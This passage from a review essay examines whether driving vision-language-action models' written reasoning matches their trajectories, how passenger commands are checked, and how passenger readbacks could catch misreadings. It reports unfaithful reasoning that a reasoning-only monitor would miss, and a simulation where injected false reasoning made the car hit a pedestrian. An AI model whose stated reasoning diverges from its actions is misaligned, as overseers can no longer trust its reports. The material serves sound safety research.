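The strongest evidence that a model's written reasoning affects its trajectory comes from replacing the reasoning and observing the path. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this with Alpamayo 1.5 in the CARLA simulator. On an empty road, they replaced the model's reasoning with text about a car ahead. After 5.9 seconds, the model had driven 20.1 metres less than it did with its own reasoning. They then put a pedestrian near the kerb and repeatedly inserted text saying that the road was clear and the car should accelerate. The car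 hit the pedestrian in all four runs, although it always stopped with its own reasoning. When a stopped car filled the lane, the false text made no difference.

These effects are probably larger than they would be on a real road. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo on real camera images, and Nguyen and colleagues expect the model to rely more on text when the images are unfamiliar.

High agreement between a model's text and its driving doesn't prove that the text controls the car. Another model, ORION, drove in agreement with its text more often than Alpamayo 1.5 did. But when the researchers took a text that made ORION slow down and shuffled the words into nonsense, the effect on the path was practically the same. Repeating the single word "depicts" slowed it almost twice as much. ORION's text and path seem to agree because both respond to the same images.

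The effect looks weaker on real recordings. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited the reasoning of four models and compared the effect of each edit with that of a harmless paraphrase. Rewriting Alpamayo 1.5's decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", moved its path by an average of 0.64 metres more than the paraphrase did, about 19% of the change caused by blanking the cameras. Deleting the sentence moved the path hardly any more than the paraphrase did, so the model drives much the same without it.

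Manalu and colleagues also found that Alpamayo 1.5's path ended on the side named in its sentence in only 71 of 155 cases, no better than chance. They judged left or right by where the path ended, without allowing for the shape of the road. The path around the trash bin would have failed that test, so the true figure is probably higher.

In *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026) ran the older Alpamayo-R1 300 times on 100 recorded scenes. They used keywords to extract objects and actions from the reasoning, then checked these against labelled obstacles and the predicted path. The overall fidelity score was 42.5%. A separate measure of whether the path matched the stated action averaged 48.3%. Nudges and lane keeping always matched, but 37.9% of stops did not.

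Some of these numbers are harsh because the scoring was strict. The researchers counted a pedestrian as relevant within 30 metres ahead or behind and 15 metres to either side, so a short sentence of reasoning lost marks if it didn't mention people on the pavement. They counted a stop only if the path ended at under 0.5 metres per second, which excludes a car still braking for a distant junction. When Mayumu and colleagues blurred and partly covered the front camera image, the path changed but the reasoning stayed the same in 14.3% of cases. This result is more worrying, because a monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed the change.

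Better driving doesn't necessarily bring better explanations. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. On 200 samples, they compared Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning. The training often improved the path even where an annotator found the reasoning unchanged or worse. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu and Rao (2026) found no correlation across models between how well they answered causal questions about a scene and how accurately they predicted a path.

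Foutter and colleagues trained a critic called Pinocchio to check five links in the chain from the scene, through the written reasoning, to the path, and rewarded their driving model for passing these checks. On recordings from Germany, all five links held in 61.4% of cases, compared with 43.4% when the reward covered only the accuracy of the path. The average path error rose slightly, from 4.17 to 4.32 metres. Gemini 3.1 Pro both labelled the critic's training data and graded the final results, so the driving model may partly have learned to produce outputs that Gemini rates highly.

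They also added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. Their model responded properly in both its reasoning and its path in 7.6% of scenes, against 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. That is about five scenes instead of three, which they describe as a 1.6-fold improvement. They acknowledge that even perfect agreement wouldn't prove that the reasoning produced the path.

These experiments suggest that the sentence Alpamayo 1.5 writes partly influences its path. A monitor still has to check the path, because a correct sentence doesn't ensure a correct manoeuvre.

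### From the passenger's command to the path

*Drive the Thoughts* used the same prompt throughout, with no passenger request. The standard prompt in *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) asks only for reasoning followed by a trajectory. *Drive the Thoughts* therefore tests whether the trajectory matches the reasoning, but not whether the reasoning matches a command.

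One of its reliable sentences is "Turn right because the one-way sign directs traffic to the right." If the passenger had said "turn left" and the car turned right, the pair would pass both tests. The model might have interpreted the command correctly and rejected it because it would send the car the wrong way up a one-way street, or it might have ignored the command completely. The sentence doesn't mention the command, so it would be the same in both cases.

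A full check would need to connect the command, the scene, the sentence and the path. Here is how it could work for "move into the left lane":

| What goes wrong | Sentence | Path | Comparison that can catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The path doesn't follow the sentence | "Change lane left" | Stays in lane | Sentence with path |
| The model misreads the command | "Change lane right" | Moves right | Command with sentence |
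| The model imagines an obstacle | "Keep lane since a car is on the left" | Stays in lane | Sentence with scene |
| The speech recogniser hears "right" | "Change lane right" | Moves right | None, unless the passenger reads the sentence |

Comparing the command with the sentence has the same timing problem as the waypoints, although it looks easiest because both are text. "Keep lane" is appropriate 15 seconds before a left turn, so the monitor would have to remember the command and work out when the car should act on it. The sentences are also unstable: changing only the random seed changed the explanation in 88 of Mayumu and colleagues' 100 scenes.

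Comparing the sentence with the scene is harder still. Yu and colleagues used human labels to remove unreliable sentences before testing their monitors, but a car would need to do this automatically. Otherwise, the monitor would also have to handle the third of sentences that were wrong.

For a simple request such as a lane change, a designer could leave out the model's written reasoning and compare the command directly with the path and the lane data, which leaves fewer chances to miss an error. The written reasoning would still be useful when the car is right not to obey, provided it mentions the request, as in "Staying in this lane because a car is alongside on the left".

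Researchers could test the whole chain from command to written reasoning to path by repeating the paired tests of *Language2Drive*, in which Alpamayo 1.5 did so badly, and recording the model's reasoning as well as its paths. If the reasoning changed with the command but the paths didn't, a monitor could catch the failure by comparing the two. If neither changed, the reasoning would match the paths, and a monitor could catch the failure only by comparing them with the command.

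## A fixed list of manoeuvres between the command and the trajectory

In the Alpamayo models, the written reasoning is only one of several influences on the path. A designer can give words more influence by having the language model reduce the passenger's command to a short statement, such as the manoeuvre label "change lane left", which another component turns into motion.

The stated manoeuvre makes a misread command easier to catch. A label from a fixed list is easier to compare with the command than free-form reasoning is, and a passenger could spot a wrong label on a screen without knowing about cost weights or Python. If the model sets the label as soon as the passenger speaks, the check can happen long before the turn appears in the predicted path.

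The drawback is that a list of six labels can express only six kinds of request. Systems with this design differ in how much the statement can express and how firmly it controls the motion.

### SteerVLA: a sentence as the only instruction

*SteerVLA* (Gao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) links two small vision-language models through a written driving instruction. The high-level model receives the front camera image, the car's recent speed and heading, and a routing instruction such as "Turn left at the next intersection". It writes some reasoning about nearby road users and then the driving instruction, for example to accelerate and make a wide left turn while watching the junction. The low-level model turns this instruction and the camera image into waypoints.

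The high-level model passes one sentence to the low-level model, which never receives the routing instruction or the reasoning. If the high-level model confuses left and right, the mistake will be in that sentence, and a monitor can check it before the low-level model generates a path.

As with Alpamayo, a model can produce a correct instruction and still fail to carry it out properly. In one test scene, a vehicle blocked the lane ahead, and both SteerVLA and SimLingo, an earlier driving model, produced the instruction to slow down and follow the blue vehicle. SteerVLA braked immediately, but SimLingo braked late and hit another vehicle.

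Free sentences can express more than labels, but they are harder to check. Gao and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite write the training sentences from recorded drives. One describes a car that accelerates and then holds its speed "while subtly drifting right". The original label for that drive was "continuing straight", but a program that searched the sentence for the word "right" might mistake the drift for a lane change. A designer could use both, giving the label to the monitor and the sentence to the low-level model.

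SteerVLA scored 90.71 on the Bench2Drive driving benchmark, compared with 85.94 for SimLingo. With SimLingo's simpler labels it still scored 88.81, so more than half of the gain came from using two models. The routing instructions came from a navigation system, not a passenger. SteerVLA's sentence describes only the next few seconds of motion, so it has the same timing problem as Alpamayo's reasoning. Each answer took 2.51 seconds. The simulator paused during that time, but a real car at 50 km/h would travel 35 metres.

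### SafeDriveVLA: six labels and a reference path for each

*SafeDriveVLA* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses word matching to turn an instruction into one of six labels: follow the road, go straight, turn left, turn right, change lane left or change lane right. An instruction containing "turn left" gets the label `turn_left`. The rule is easy to inspect and always gives the same result for the same instruction, but "don't turn left yet" could also be labelled `turn_left` because it contains the same words. The test instructions came from fixed sets of paraphrases, so the results don't show how well the matching would handle a passenger's own phrasing.

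Each label has a reference path, the average of 2.5 seconds of driving from 20,000 training examples. The average paths for lane changes hardly moved sideways, because most examples came from before the car crossed into the next lane. The researchers therefore set a sideways shift of 3.5 metres by hand.

A world model, which is a network that predicts how a scene will develop after a given action, then predicts what would happen if the car followed the reference path exactly. The driving model receives this prediction, the camera image and the original instruction. Before it produces a path, it outputs one of three modes:

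- **Strict:** carry out the instruction now.
- **Cautious:** carry it out while giving way to hazards.
- **Fallback:** override it, for example by waiting or braking.

The driving model still has the original words, so the label only partly controls the path. A monitor would have to compare the command with the label and then the label with the path.

Xie and colleagues tested whether the car followed instructions on 210 simulated routes with no other traffic and only green lights. They also tested 150 routes where the instruction was dangerous in that particular scene, such as speeding up to 15 metres per second while a pedestrian was crossing:

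| Model | Safe manoeuvres carried out | Speed error (m/s) | Collisions after unsafe instructions | Traffic violations after unsafe instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo, told to follow instructions | 55.6% | 1.31 | 166 | 57 |
| SimLingo, told to put safety first | 55.6% | 1.67 | 60 | 61 |
| SafeDriveVLA without modes or predictions | 55.1% | 2.62 | 46 | 47 |
| SafeDriveVLA with modes only | 59.8% | 4.05 | 40 | 10 |
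| Full SafeDriveVLA | 83.0% | 4.28 | 38 | 9 |

The modes reduced traffic violations, but the car still often failed to carry out safe instructions. Adding the predictions led it to carry out many more of them. It completed 63.6% of left lane changes and 72.4% of right ones, while neither version of SimLingo completed any.

The speed error of 4.28 metres per second is about 15 km/h. No label contains a speed, so the world model uses the same "follow the road" reference path whether the passenger asks for 20 km/h or 50. But this explains only part of the error, because most of the increase came when the researchers added the modes, which made the car more cautious.

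### Was the command misread or overridden?

In one of the unsafe scenes, the instruction was to turn left at 8 metres per second without stopping. The car prepared to turn, but a white vehicle was in the way, so it switched to fallback and went straight. This avoided a collision, but to a passenger it would look as if the car had misread the command.

The label and the mode together can distinguish the two cases. If the label is "turn left" and the mode is fallback, the system identified the request and overrode it. If the label is "go straight" and the mode is strict, the system probably misread the request. A passenger shown both could tell whether to repeat the command or wait.

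The car couldn't announce every fallback, though. Of 3,225 sampled training frames, 44% had this mode, partly because it includes waiting at a red light. The predicted mode matched the training label in 90.2% of 600 test frames, but in only 77% of the frames with left turns. Simple rules assigned the labels from the recorded motion, so even a perfect match wouldn't prove that the model had identified why the car was waiting.

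Another test comes close to simulating a misread command. In 300 recorded scenes, Xie and colleagues replaced the correct navigation command with a left or right turn that would cause a collision or take the car off its proper part of the road. All four driving models did worse. AutoVLA's score fell from 88.2 to 70.7 out of 100, and the most resistant model, CuriousVLA, fell from 90.6 to 84.4. Driving models therefore can't be relied on to reject a wrong label, even when the scene shows the danger.

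### Jev: questions about the command, then predictions for each action

The driving agent in *Jev with Foresight* settles what the command means before it decides how to drive. When the passenger speaks, the decision model, Jev, answers four questions:

- Does the command explicitly ask for something dangerous or illegal?
- Is it unrelated to driving?
- How aggressively should the car drive, on a scale from 0 to 4?
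- Which manoeuvre does it request: none, stop, change lane left, change lane right, or let another vehicle merge?

The system carries out the command, refuses it, ignores it or holds it for clarification, depending on the answers. A lane change request stays active until Jev determines that the car has completed it or the passenger says something else. A monitor can therefore compare the command with a stable label while the car waits for a gap.

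The researchers tested the questions on 138 commands in English and Chinese, of which 105 were safe, 23 unsafe and 10 borderline. Jev blocked all 23 unsafe commands and none of the safe ones, and it chose the right manoeuvre in 98.9% of the relevant cases. It typically took 0.136 seconds. GPT-4o-mini also blocked every unsafe command and no safe ones, which suggests that the unsafe commands were fairly easy to recognise. There were also only 23 of them, and even if they were a random sample, zero misses would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 12%.

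Stating the request in a standard form also improved the driving. In ten test scenes, the car achieved the passenger's intent in 90% of trials when the driving step received Jev's interpretation as well as the original words, but in only 65% when it received the original words alone. The drop was mainly due to paraphrases and Chinese commands. Success was defined measurably; for example, a request to go faster had to raise the average speed by at least 2 metres per second.

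Every half second, Jev then chooses one of five actions: left, right, faster, slower or no change. A small language model predicts how nearby vehicles would move over the next two seconds after each action, and ordinary code works out whether the car would hit anything. It marks an action as dangerous if, at current speeds, a collision would be less than 1.5 seconds away. The researchers compared these warnings with a simple method that assumes other vehicles keep their speed and heading:

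| Test | Prediction method | Dangerous actions detected | Safe actions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated traffic | Constant speed and heading | 89.1% | 6.1% |
| Simulated traffic | Language model | 94.6% | 2.9% |
| Replayed motorway traffic | Constant speed and heading | 92.3% | 17.0% |
| Replayed motorway traffic | Language model | 92.7% | 10.0% |

With the predictions, collisions in simulated merging fell from 26.0% to 2.4%. The simple method reduced them to 2.8%, so most of the benefit came from having any prediction. The language model's main advantage was predicting when following drivers would brake, so the car stopped sooner when the passenger asked.

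These detection and false alarm rates cover dangerous actions, not misread commands. If a misread command led to a change into a clear lane, it would be correct to raise no warning.

### SanDRA: checking whether an action is safely possible

Jev's predictions give a single expected future for each combination of actions. Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025), in *SanDRA*, use a stricter method, reachability analysis, which calculates all the states a vehicle could reach. A language model ranks a few pairs of actions from best to worst. Each pair combines a speed action (keep, accelerate, decelerate or stop) with a lane action (follow the lane, move left or move right). Software translates each action into a formula with exact limits. In plain words, four of them are:

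```
ACCELERATE:   at every moment, acceleration is above 0.2 m/s²
STOP:         at some point the car stops, and it stays stopped
FOLLOW-LANE:  at every moment, the car is in its current lane
LEFT-LANE:    at some point the car is in the left lane, and it stays there
```

The software then calculates the reachable set, which is the positions and speeds the car could have at each time step while satisfying the formulas and avoiding the space that other road users may occupy. If the set becomes empty before the planning period ends, the car can't carry out the action safely, and the software tries the next pair.

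In one example, a car approached a junction at 28 km/h and the user's command was "drive faster". GPT-4o suggested these three pairs:

| Rank | Suggested actions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accelerate and move right | Rejected: no safe state left after 2.4 seconds |
| 2 | Keep speed and move right | Rejected because of a collision |
| 3 | Decelerate and follow the lane | Passed the collision test |

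When Lin and colleagues added formal versions of three German traffic rules, even the last pair failed. The car was going too fast to keep a safe distance without braking abruptly, so the system used a backup plan that brought it to a standstill. That was the right decision, even though the passenger had asked to go faster. The ranked list still records that "accelerate" came first and that the safety check rejected it, which the car could use to explain why it was braking.

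The software deliberately calculates a slightly larger set than the car can reach, so an empty set means the action is impossible under the model's assumptions. If the set isn't empty, a planner still has to find an actual path inside it, and SanDRA computes the backup plan in parallel in case this fails.

The guarantee also depends on the predictions for other road users. SanDRA can use each vehicle's most likely path, or a much more cautious prediction that covers everything the vehicle could do within assumed limits. If another driver exceeds those limits, the guarantee no longer holds.

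None of this covers the passenger's intent, because the formula comes from the language model's chosen action, not the command. In Lin and colleagues' results on 800 recorded urban scenes, the model's first choice was safe in 74% to 92% of scenes, depending on the type of manoeuvre, but it matched what the human driver did in at most 52%. Several actions can be reasonable in the same scene, so these figures don't measure how often the model misread a command.

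The formulas could still help with an intent check. Lin and colleagues already use them to label recorded drives, and a monitor could use them to test whether a planned path matches its label. That would give a definite yes or no without a language model as judge. The definitions would need care, however. A car that speeds up and then holds its new speed doesn't satisfy `ACCELERATE`, because its acceleration must stay above the limit throughout.

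### Requests that don't fit the list

Each system leaves out something that a passenger might reasonably ask for:

| System | What its statement can express | A request it can't express properly |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDriveVLA | Six road and lane manoeuvres | "A bit slower, please" |
| Jev | Stopping, lane changes, letting a vehicle merge and a driving style | "Take the next left" |
| SanDRA | Four speed actions combined with three lane actions | "Stop behind the white van" |
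| SteerVLA | A short sentence | Anything its low-level model hasn't learned to follow |

The worst outcome is a valid label that leaves out part of the request. One command in the Jev tests was "Please pull over and stop the car". The simulated road had no hard shoulder, so the car stopped in its lane, and the researchers counted this as success. That is fair in a simulator, but stopping in a lane on a real motorway could be fatal.

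As with planner parameters, the model needs a way to decline, such as a "none of these" label, and the system should tell the passenger when the model uses it. More labels also help, up to a point. `stop_at(place)` could handle the white van if the car can identify it, and two labels in sequence could handle an overtake followed by a return to the original lane. But once labels have places, conditions and an order, the list is a small programming language with the same checking problems as generated code.

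### Voice commands in cars on sale

Tesla's production cars are far from these experiments. In April 2026, Tesla's support page stated that Grok, its voice assistant, did not issue commands to the vehicle. The *Voice Commands* page of the owner's manual lists commands that the older voice system accepts, including climate, wipers, navigation and phone calls, some of which work only when the car is in Park.

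According to Electrek, Grok could already set navigation, and a software update in summer 2026 let it also make phone calls, play music, adjust the climate and open the glovebox. Most of these are cabin functions. Navigation affects where the car goes, but the driver can see the destination and route on the map and correct them before the car reaches the turn.

Tesla has also announced plans for direct driving commands. TeslaMagz, an enthusiast site, reports that Elon Musk promised commands such as "turn right here" in about three months, which would have meant around September 2026. Basenor's *Tesla Confirms Grok Will Take FSD Driving Commands Soon* reports that Tesla's head of AI confirmed the plan in July for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the company's driver-assistance system. Neither report describes a released feature or explains whether Grok would choose a label, change the route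 or pass the words to the driving model.

Other carmakers are putting vision-language-action models into production vehicles. Xie and colleagues mention Li Auto's customer cars and NVIDIA's plan to bring Alpamayo to the Mercedes-Benz CLA. But a car that uses such a model to drive does not necessarily accept driving instructions from its passengers.

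## Asking the passenger to confirm before the change takes effect

A passenger who asks for the left lane and hears "Moving to the right lane, is that correct?" can prevent the mistake by saying no, whether the speech recogniser mistranscribed the request or the language model mixed up the lanes. The passenger can compare the car's output with what they meant, while the monitors described so far compare it with a transcript.

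Pilots do something similar when they repeat an air traffic controller's instruction so that the controller can listen for errors. Hospitals have tried this kind of repetition too, and *Introducing standardized "readbacks" to improve patient safety in surgery* reports a survey of 92 healthcare providers. But pilots and controllers are trained and use set phrases, while a passenger may be looking at a phone and only half listening.

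The system restates the change it is about to make and waits for the passenger to respond, while the car keeps its old settings. If the passenger objects, the system revises the change and restates it. It applies the change only when the passenger accepts. How many errors this catches depends on what the system restates and where the restatement comes from.

### Approving a description of new weights

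Martinez-Baselga and colleagues built this procedure into their system for setting six cost weights and a reference speed. GPT-4o-mini writes the scores, the speed and a short description of the change in one answer. The passenger gets only the description, which the prompt requires to be free of technical details. If the passenger objects, the software adds the objection to the conversation and the model writes a complete new answer. The planner keeps its old weights until the passenger explicitly accepts the change.

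In one published dialogue, the passenger is "running super late" and wants the car to be "super fast". The model proposes a reference speed of 54 km/h, describes the change as quicker acceleration, sharper turns and a higher target speed, and prompts the passenger to confirm that this was the intention. The passenger answers, "No, keep it safe though, there is a lot of traffic." The model then lowers the reference speed to 43 km/h, cuts the speed score from 7 to 5 and raises the collision score from 5 to 7. When the scores are converted to weights, the collision weight rises from about 32 times the speed weight to about 64 times, so the parameters changed in the direction the passenger wanted.

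The researchers published four such dialogues, with the parameters before and after each correction and the resulting motion in the simulated merge. Correcting a proposal produced much the same parameters as making the two requests one after the other.

These tests show that the model can revise a proposal, but not that a readback catches misread commands, because none of the four first proposals misread the command. One passenger rejects the proposal because they are no longer dizzy. Two add a condition, and the fourth says "No" and then repeats the original request word for word. The replies were also scripted, so the tests can't show whether a real passenger would miss an error.

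A proper test of confirmation would include deliberate mistakes. For example, researchers could tell passengers who had asked to slow down that the car was about to speed up, and count how many accepted. But even an attentive passenger couldn't catch an error if the description matched the request and only the numbers behind it were wrong.

### When the description and the numbers differ

That can happen in this system because the same model writes both. In the second proposal for the passenger who was running late, the description includes "The target speed has been slightly increased", although the model had just cut its proposed speed from 54 to 43 km/h.

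The sentence may still be true. The car was using its old settings, and if its reference speed was 36 km/h, the value that "drive normally" produced in the same tests, then 43 km/h is a slight increase. But a passenger who has just rejected a fast proposal could easily take the sentence to mean that the car will go even faster than that proposal. "Target speed 43 km/h, now 36" would have been clearer without being very technical.

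Other descriptions leave out the most important number. The description for the passenger who was very late mentions faster acceleration and quick reactions but not the reference speed, which was set to 72 km/h.

For the dizzy passenger, the description of gentler turns and no sudden acceleration matched the numbers, but the simulated ride was no smoother than normal driving.

Martinez-Baselga and colleagues acknowledge that explanations from language models can be unreliable and that their work doesn't solve this. They rely on the passenger to make further corrections during the drive, which helps only if the passenger notices something wrong.

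### Letting ordinary code write the description

A designer can close the first gap by having a fixed rule produce the description from the model's actual output. *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that does this for people who can't read SQL, the language of database queries. It translates each part of a query with grammar rules, so that `SELECT` becomes "Return" and `ORDER BY` becomes "Sort the records based on". The user corrects a wrong step by editing its sentence, and the software changes the matching part of the query. In a study with 24 people, users completed almost twice as many tasks correctly with this system as with one earlier tool, and almost four times as many as with another.

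In *What It Wants Me To Say*, Liu, Sarkar and colleagues (2023) did the same for spreadsheet users, who never saw the generated Python code. The system translated the code back into a plain command that the user could edit and resubmit. In another study with 24 people, this made it easier to recover from the system's mistakes.

Applied to the overtaking program from LaMPilot, a rule of this kind might produce:

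```
1. Wait until the right lane is safe to enter, with no time limit.
2. Move into the right lane.
3. While the distance to the other car is below zero,
   drive at 1.5 times its speed (now 168 km/h).
4. End. The car stays in the right lane.
```

A passenger can object to 168 km/h, or see that the car won't return to its lane, without knowing Python. The last sentence needs a special rule because the program has no line about returning, so a literal translation would leave that sentence out. The third step is accurate but nearly useless, because a passenger can't tell from it whether the program's distance test is reversed.

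Cost weights are harder to describe because they have no everyday meaning. A rule could generate a message that the acceleration penalty has fallen by half, but few passengers would know how that changes the ride. The system could instead simulate the next ten seconds with the old and new weights and describe the difference. The driving agent in *Jev with Foresight* already has code of this kind, which turns predicted paths into short phrases about collisions, the final lane and the final speed, though it sends them to the decision model rather than the passenger.

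Some evidence suggests that seeing results helps people without much technical knowledge. In *IntelliExplain* (2024), beginners who used an ordinary chat model to correct its faulty code succeeded with only 10% of the database queries and 26% of the Python programs. Another group, who got improved explanations and could see the code's output, did better on both.

However, a simulated run shows how the car would behave only in the simulated traffic. In the slow merge, the 72 km/h setting would have looked almost the same as the 36 km/h one, and a passenger could have approved it without knowing how the car would behave on an open road. A readback for parameters therefore needs to include the new limits as well as the predicted effect.

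For a trajectory, the simplest readback is a line on a screen, drawn directly from the waypoints over a map or camera image. This avoids the errors that a description in words could introduce. But the model may replace the approved plan a tenth of a second later, so the passenger has to confirm something that lasts longer, such as a manoeuvre label or a route, and the system has to check each new path against it.

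| Output | What the passenger could see or hear | Misreading it can expose | Misreading it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner parameters | "Target speed 60 km/h, now 50" | A higher speed after "slow down" | Weights that make the ride rougher |
| Program | The steps in order, with current values | The wrong lane or a missing return | A wrong condition that sounds reasonable |
| Trajectory | A line on the road ahead | A turn to the wrong side in the next few seconds | A later wrong turn, or the wrong speed if the line shows only position |

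### A taxi that asks the same question every time

The taxi design in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* uses GPT-4.1-mini to turn every request into one of three phrases, "drive faster", "drive more carefully" or "stop", and to ask the passenger, "You want me to [action], is this correct?" The software then converts the phrase into 0, 1 or 2 for the driving system. Because each phrase has a fixed number, the passenger approves the same instruction that the car receives.

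The model classified 32 of 33 test requests correctly. It misread the other, a request to stop, as "drive more carefully", and a passenger asked to confirm that change could have caught the error. However, the researchers tested the model on a prepared list of requests and did not test whether passengers catch such errors when asked to confirm.

The cost is that most of a detailed request disappears. Here are some requests and the closest question the taxi could ask:

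| Passenger's request | Closest question | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| "Slow down until we're past the school" | Drive more carefully? | When to speed up again |
| "Keep further back from that lorry" | Drive more carefully? | Which vehicle, and what to change |
| "Pull up at the second entrance" | Stop? | The place |
| "Take the next left" | None fits | Everything |

The third request is the most dangerous of these. A passenger who wants to get out at the second entrance would naturally answer yes to "You want me to stop, is this correct?" But the stop command means an immediate halt, and the simulated road has one lane in each direction. The passenger would have confirmed a misreading because the question didn't say that the car would stop immediately. For the last request, the prompt still requires one of the three phrases.

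A passenger can agree to a phrase and still get a change they didn't expect. In 25 simulated runs of each driving style, the "faster" car averaged 4.51 metres per second and the "careful" one 4.40, a difference of about 2.5%. The time gap to the vehicle in front differed much more, at 3.0 seconds for the faster car and 6.4 for the careful one. In that traffic, "Shall I follow the car in front more closely?" would have described the change more accurately.

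### Deciding whether to ask

The taxi asks about every request, even an emergency stop. A more selective system has to decide which commands it can carry out immediately. Afroze, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Action*, tested five language models on this decision with 202 written scenarios. Each scenario gives the command, who is speaking, what the car is doing and which functions are available. The model must choose one of seven responses:

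| Decision | When it is correct | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Execute | The request is clear, safe, authorised and possible | 41 |
| Refuse | It is unsafe or the speaker isn't authorised | 57 |
| Clarify | It is ambiguous or incomplete | 20 |
| Require confirmation | It may be allowed but affects safety, access or privacy | 20 |
| Require manual control | The driver should use the physical or built-in controls | 20 |
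| Emergency response | There is a medical, safety or driving emergency | 16 |
| No tool call | The car lacks the function | 28 |

For example, a driver in a parked car can set the temperature without being asked to confirm, but the assistant should check first if a passenger wants all the doors unlocked. If the driver asks to turn off lane assist at highway speed, the assistant should leave the driver to do it manually. Lynk & Co also switched to manual control for headlights after the crash described in the first section.

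| Model | All decisions correct (of 202) | Clarify correct (of 20) | Confirmation correct (of 20) | Wrongly executed (of 161) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81 (40.1%) | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 124 (61.4%) | 11 | 9 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 168 (83.2%) | 15 | 16 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 180 (89.1%) | 19 | 19 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 178 (88.1%) | 18 | 19 | 2 |

The differences between the last three models are small enough to be due to chance. The two Llama models, which could run inside a car without a network connection, did much worse. The smaller one wrongly executed few commands, partly because it refused 17 of the 41 it should have carried out.

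These scores probably overstate the models' ability. Afroze and colleagues gave each model written rules for choosing among the seven decisions and used the same rules to set the correct answers. The scenarios also assume a perfect transcript. The in-car assistant with the verification harness had to complete whole tasks, and it succeeded in only half of its tries on ambiguous requests.

The benchmark's "require confirmation" applies to commands with sensitive consequences, however clearly the model has understood them, so it also differs from a readback. If a driver says "left", the transcript has "right" and the request looks routine, the correct decision under these rules is to execute the command as transcribed. "Clarify" doesn't catch the error either, because the wrong transcript is clear.

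*Jev with Foresight* has a similar limit. Its decision model estimates the probability that a command is unsafe. The system refuses the command at 0.8 or above and holds it for clarification between 0.2 and 0.8. The model also gives a probability for each manoeuvre, so a designer could add a rule that makes the car ask when the meaning is unclear, for example if "left" got 0.5 and "right" 0.4. The scoring instructions in *LoCar* (2026), a test of in-car assistants, similarly require the assistant to check with the user before acting on a guess about missing information. But a rule based on uncertainty would miss any misreading to which the model gives a high probability.

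### The habit of saying yes

If passengers keep listening, asking every time would also let them catch the model's confident mistakes. At the error rate of the racecar assistant from the first section, a passenger would hear about 41 correct readbacks for each wrong one.

People probably don't stay alert under those conditions, although the evidence comes from programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who used a coding assistant that asked for permission before running commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

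Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the permission requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers worked in a test environment where none of their own projects were at risk, and a passenger has more to lose. A passenger also has an easier question to answer, since it concerns something they said a few seconds ago. These figures don't establish the rate for cars, but it would be rash to assume that passengers catch nearly everything.

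How closely people review a request seems to depend on what it contains. Anthropic's users rejected only 3% of single permission requests but 39% of the plans that the assistant proposed, though some of those users must have wanted a different plan rather than read more closely. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about AI agents and found that users' review of the agents' actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these 105, users had switched to approving everything automatically. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. Asking a passenger to approve a speed weight of 4.57 would likewise leave out how the car's driving would change.

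Saying no should also be as easy as saying yes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system and corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. In the loop by Martinez-Baselga and colleagues, a passenger who says "no" has to explain the problem and listen to another description, while "yes" ends the conversation, so a tired passenger might accept a proposal that is only nearly right. For a simple mix-up, the car could accept "no, left" as a complete correction.

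People may also want fewer questions from a system that is usually right. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) studied how eight people dealt with AI agents' errors on tasks with several steps. Seven disliked having to confirm only at the end, but participants were happy with fewer checks when the agent was accurate. That is reasonable for office work, where they could redo a step, but a car can't undo a turn it has already made.

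### When the question itself is a hazard

Some commands are too urgent to confirm first. If a passenger shouts "stop!" because a child is about to run into the road, a car that asks for confirmation keeps moving while it asks. The same applies to "turn left here" close to a junction. A question can also distract a driver who is supposed to be supervising the car.

The designer also has to decide what the car should do if the passenger doesn't reply. In the system by Martinez-Baselga and colleagues, nothing changes until the passenger accepts. This is sensible if the passenger asked to go faster. But a passenger who asks for a gentler ride because they feel ill may not want to discuss it, and the car would keep driving as before.

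It makes more sense to base the rule on the consequences of misreading the command. The car can slow down slightly at once, announce "Slowing to 40" and let the passenger cancel, because a small mistaken reduction is usually easy to undo. If there is time, it should ask before speeding up or changing lanes. For an urgent "stop", it can start braking as much as the traffic behind allows and, while slowing, ask where to pull over. If a requested turn is too close for a question, the car can stay on its route and tell the passenger it has done so.

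## Measuring the check: misses, false alarms and delay

Asking the passenger before every lane change makes sense only if the car misreads lane-change commands often enough to justify the questions. The usual driving scores don't measure how often that happens, but a developer can measure it directly. The same test shows how many misreadings a check catches, how many correct commands it holds up and how long it takes.

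### A test that starts from a known meaning

The researchers first need to know what each speaker meant. One way is to show volunteers a picture of a manoeuvre, without any words, and let them ask for it however they like. The test then has five steps:

1. Record the volunteers. Have other people, who can see the traffic scene but not the picture, write down what they take each command to mean. If they disagree, move the command to a separate set in which the right response is a question.
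2. Reword each command several times, as Hamid and colleagues did with navigation instructions, make sure the meaning hasn't changed, and record the new versions.
3. Play the recordings to the whole system, and save the model's output and the check's verdict before the car moves.
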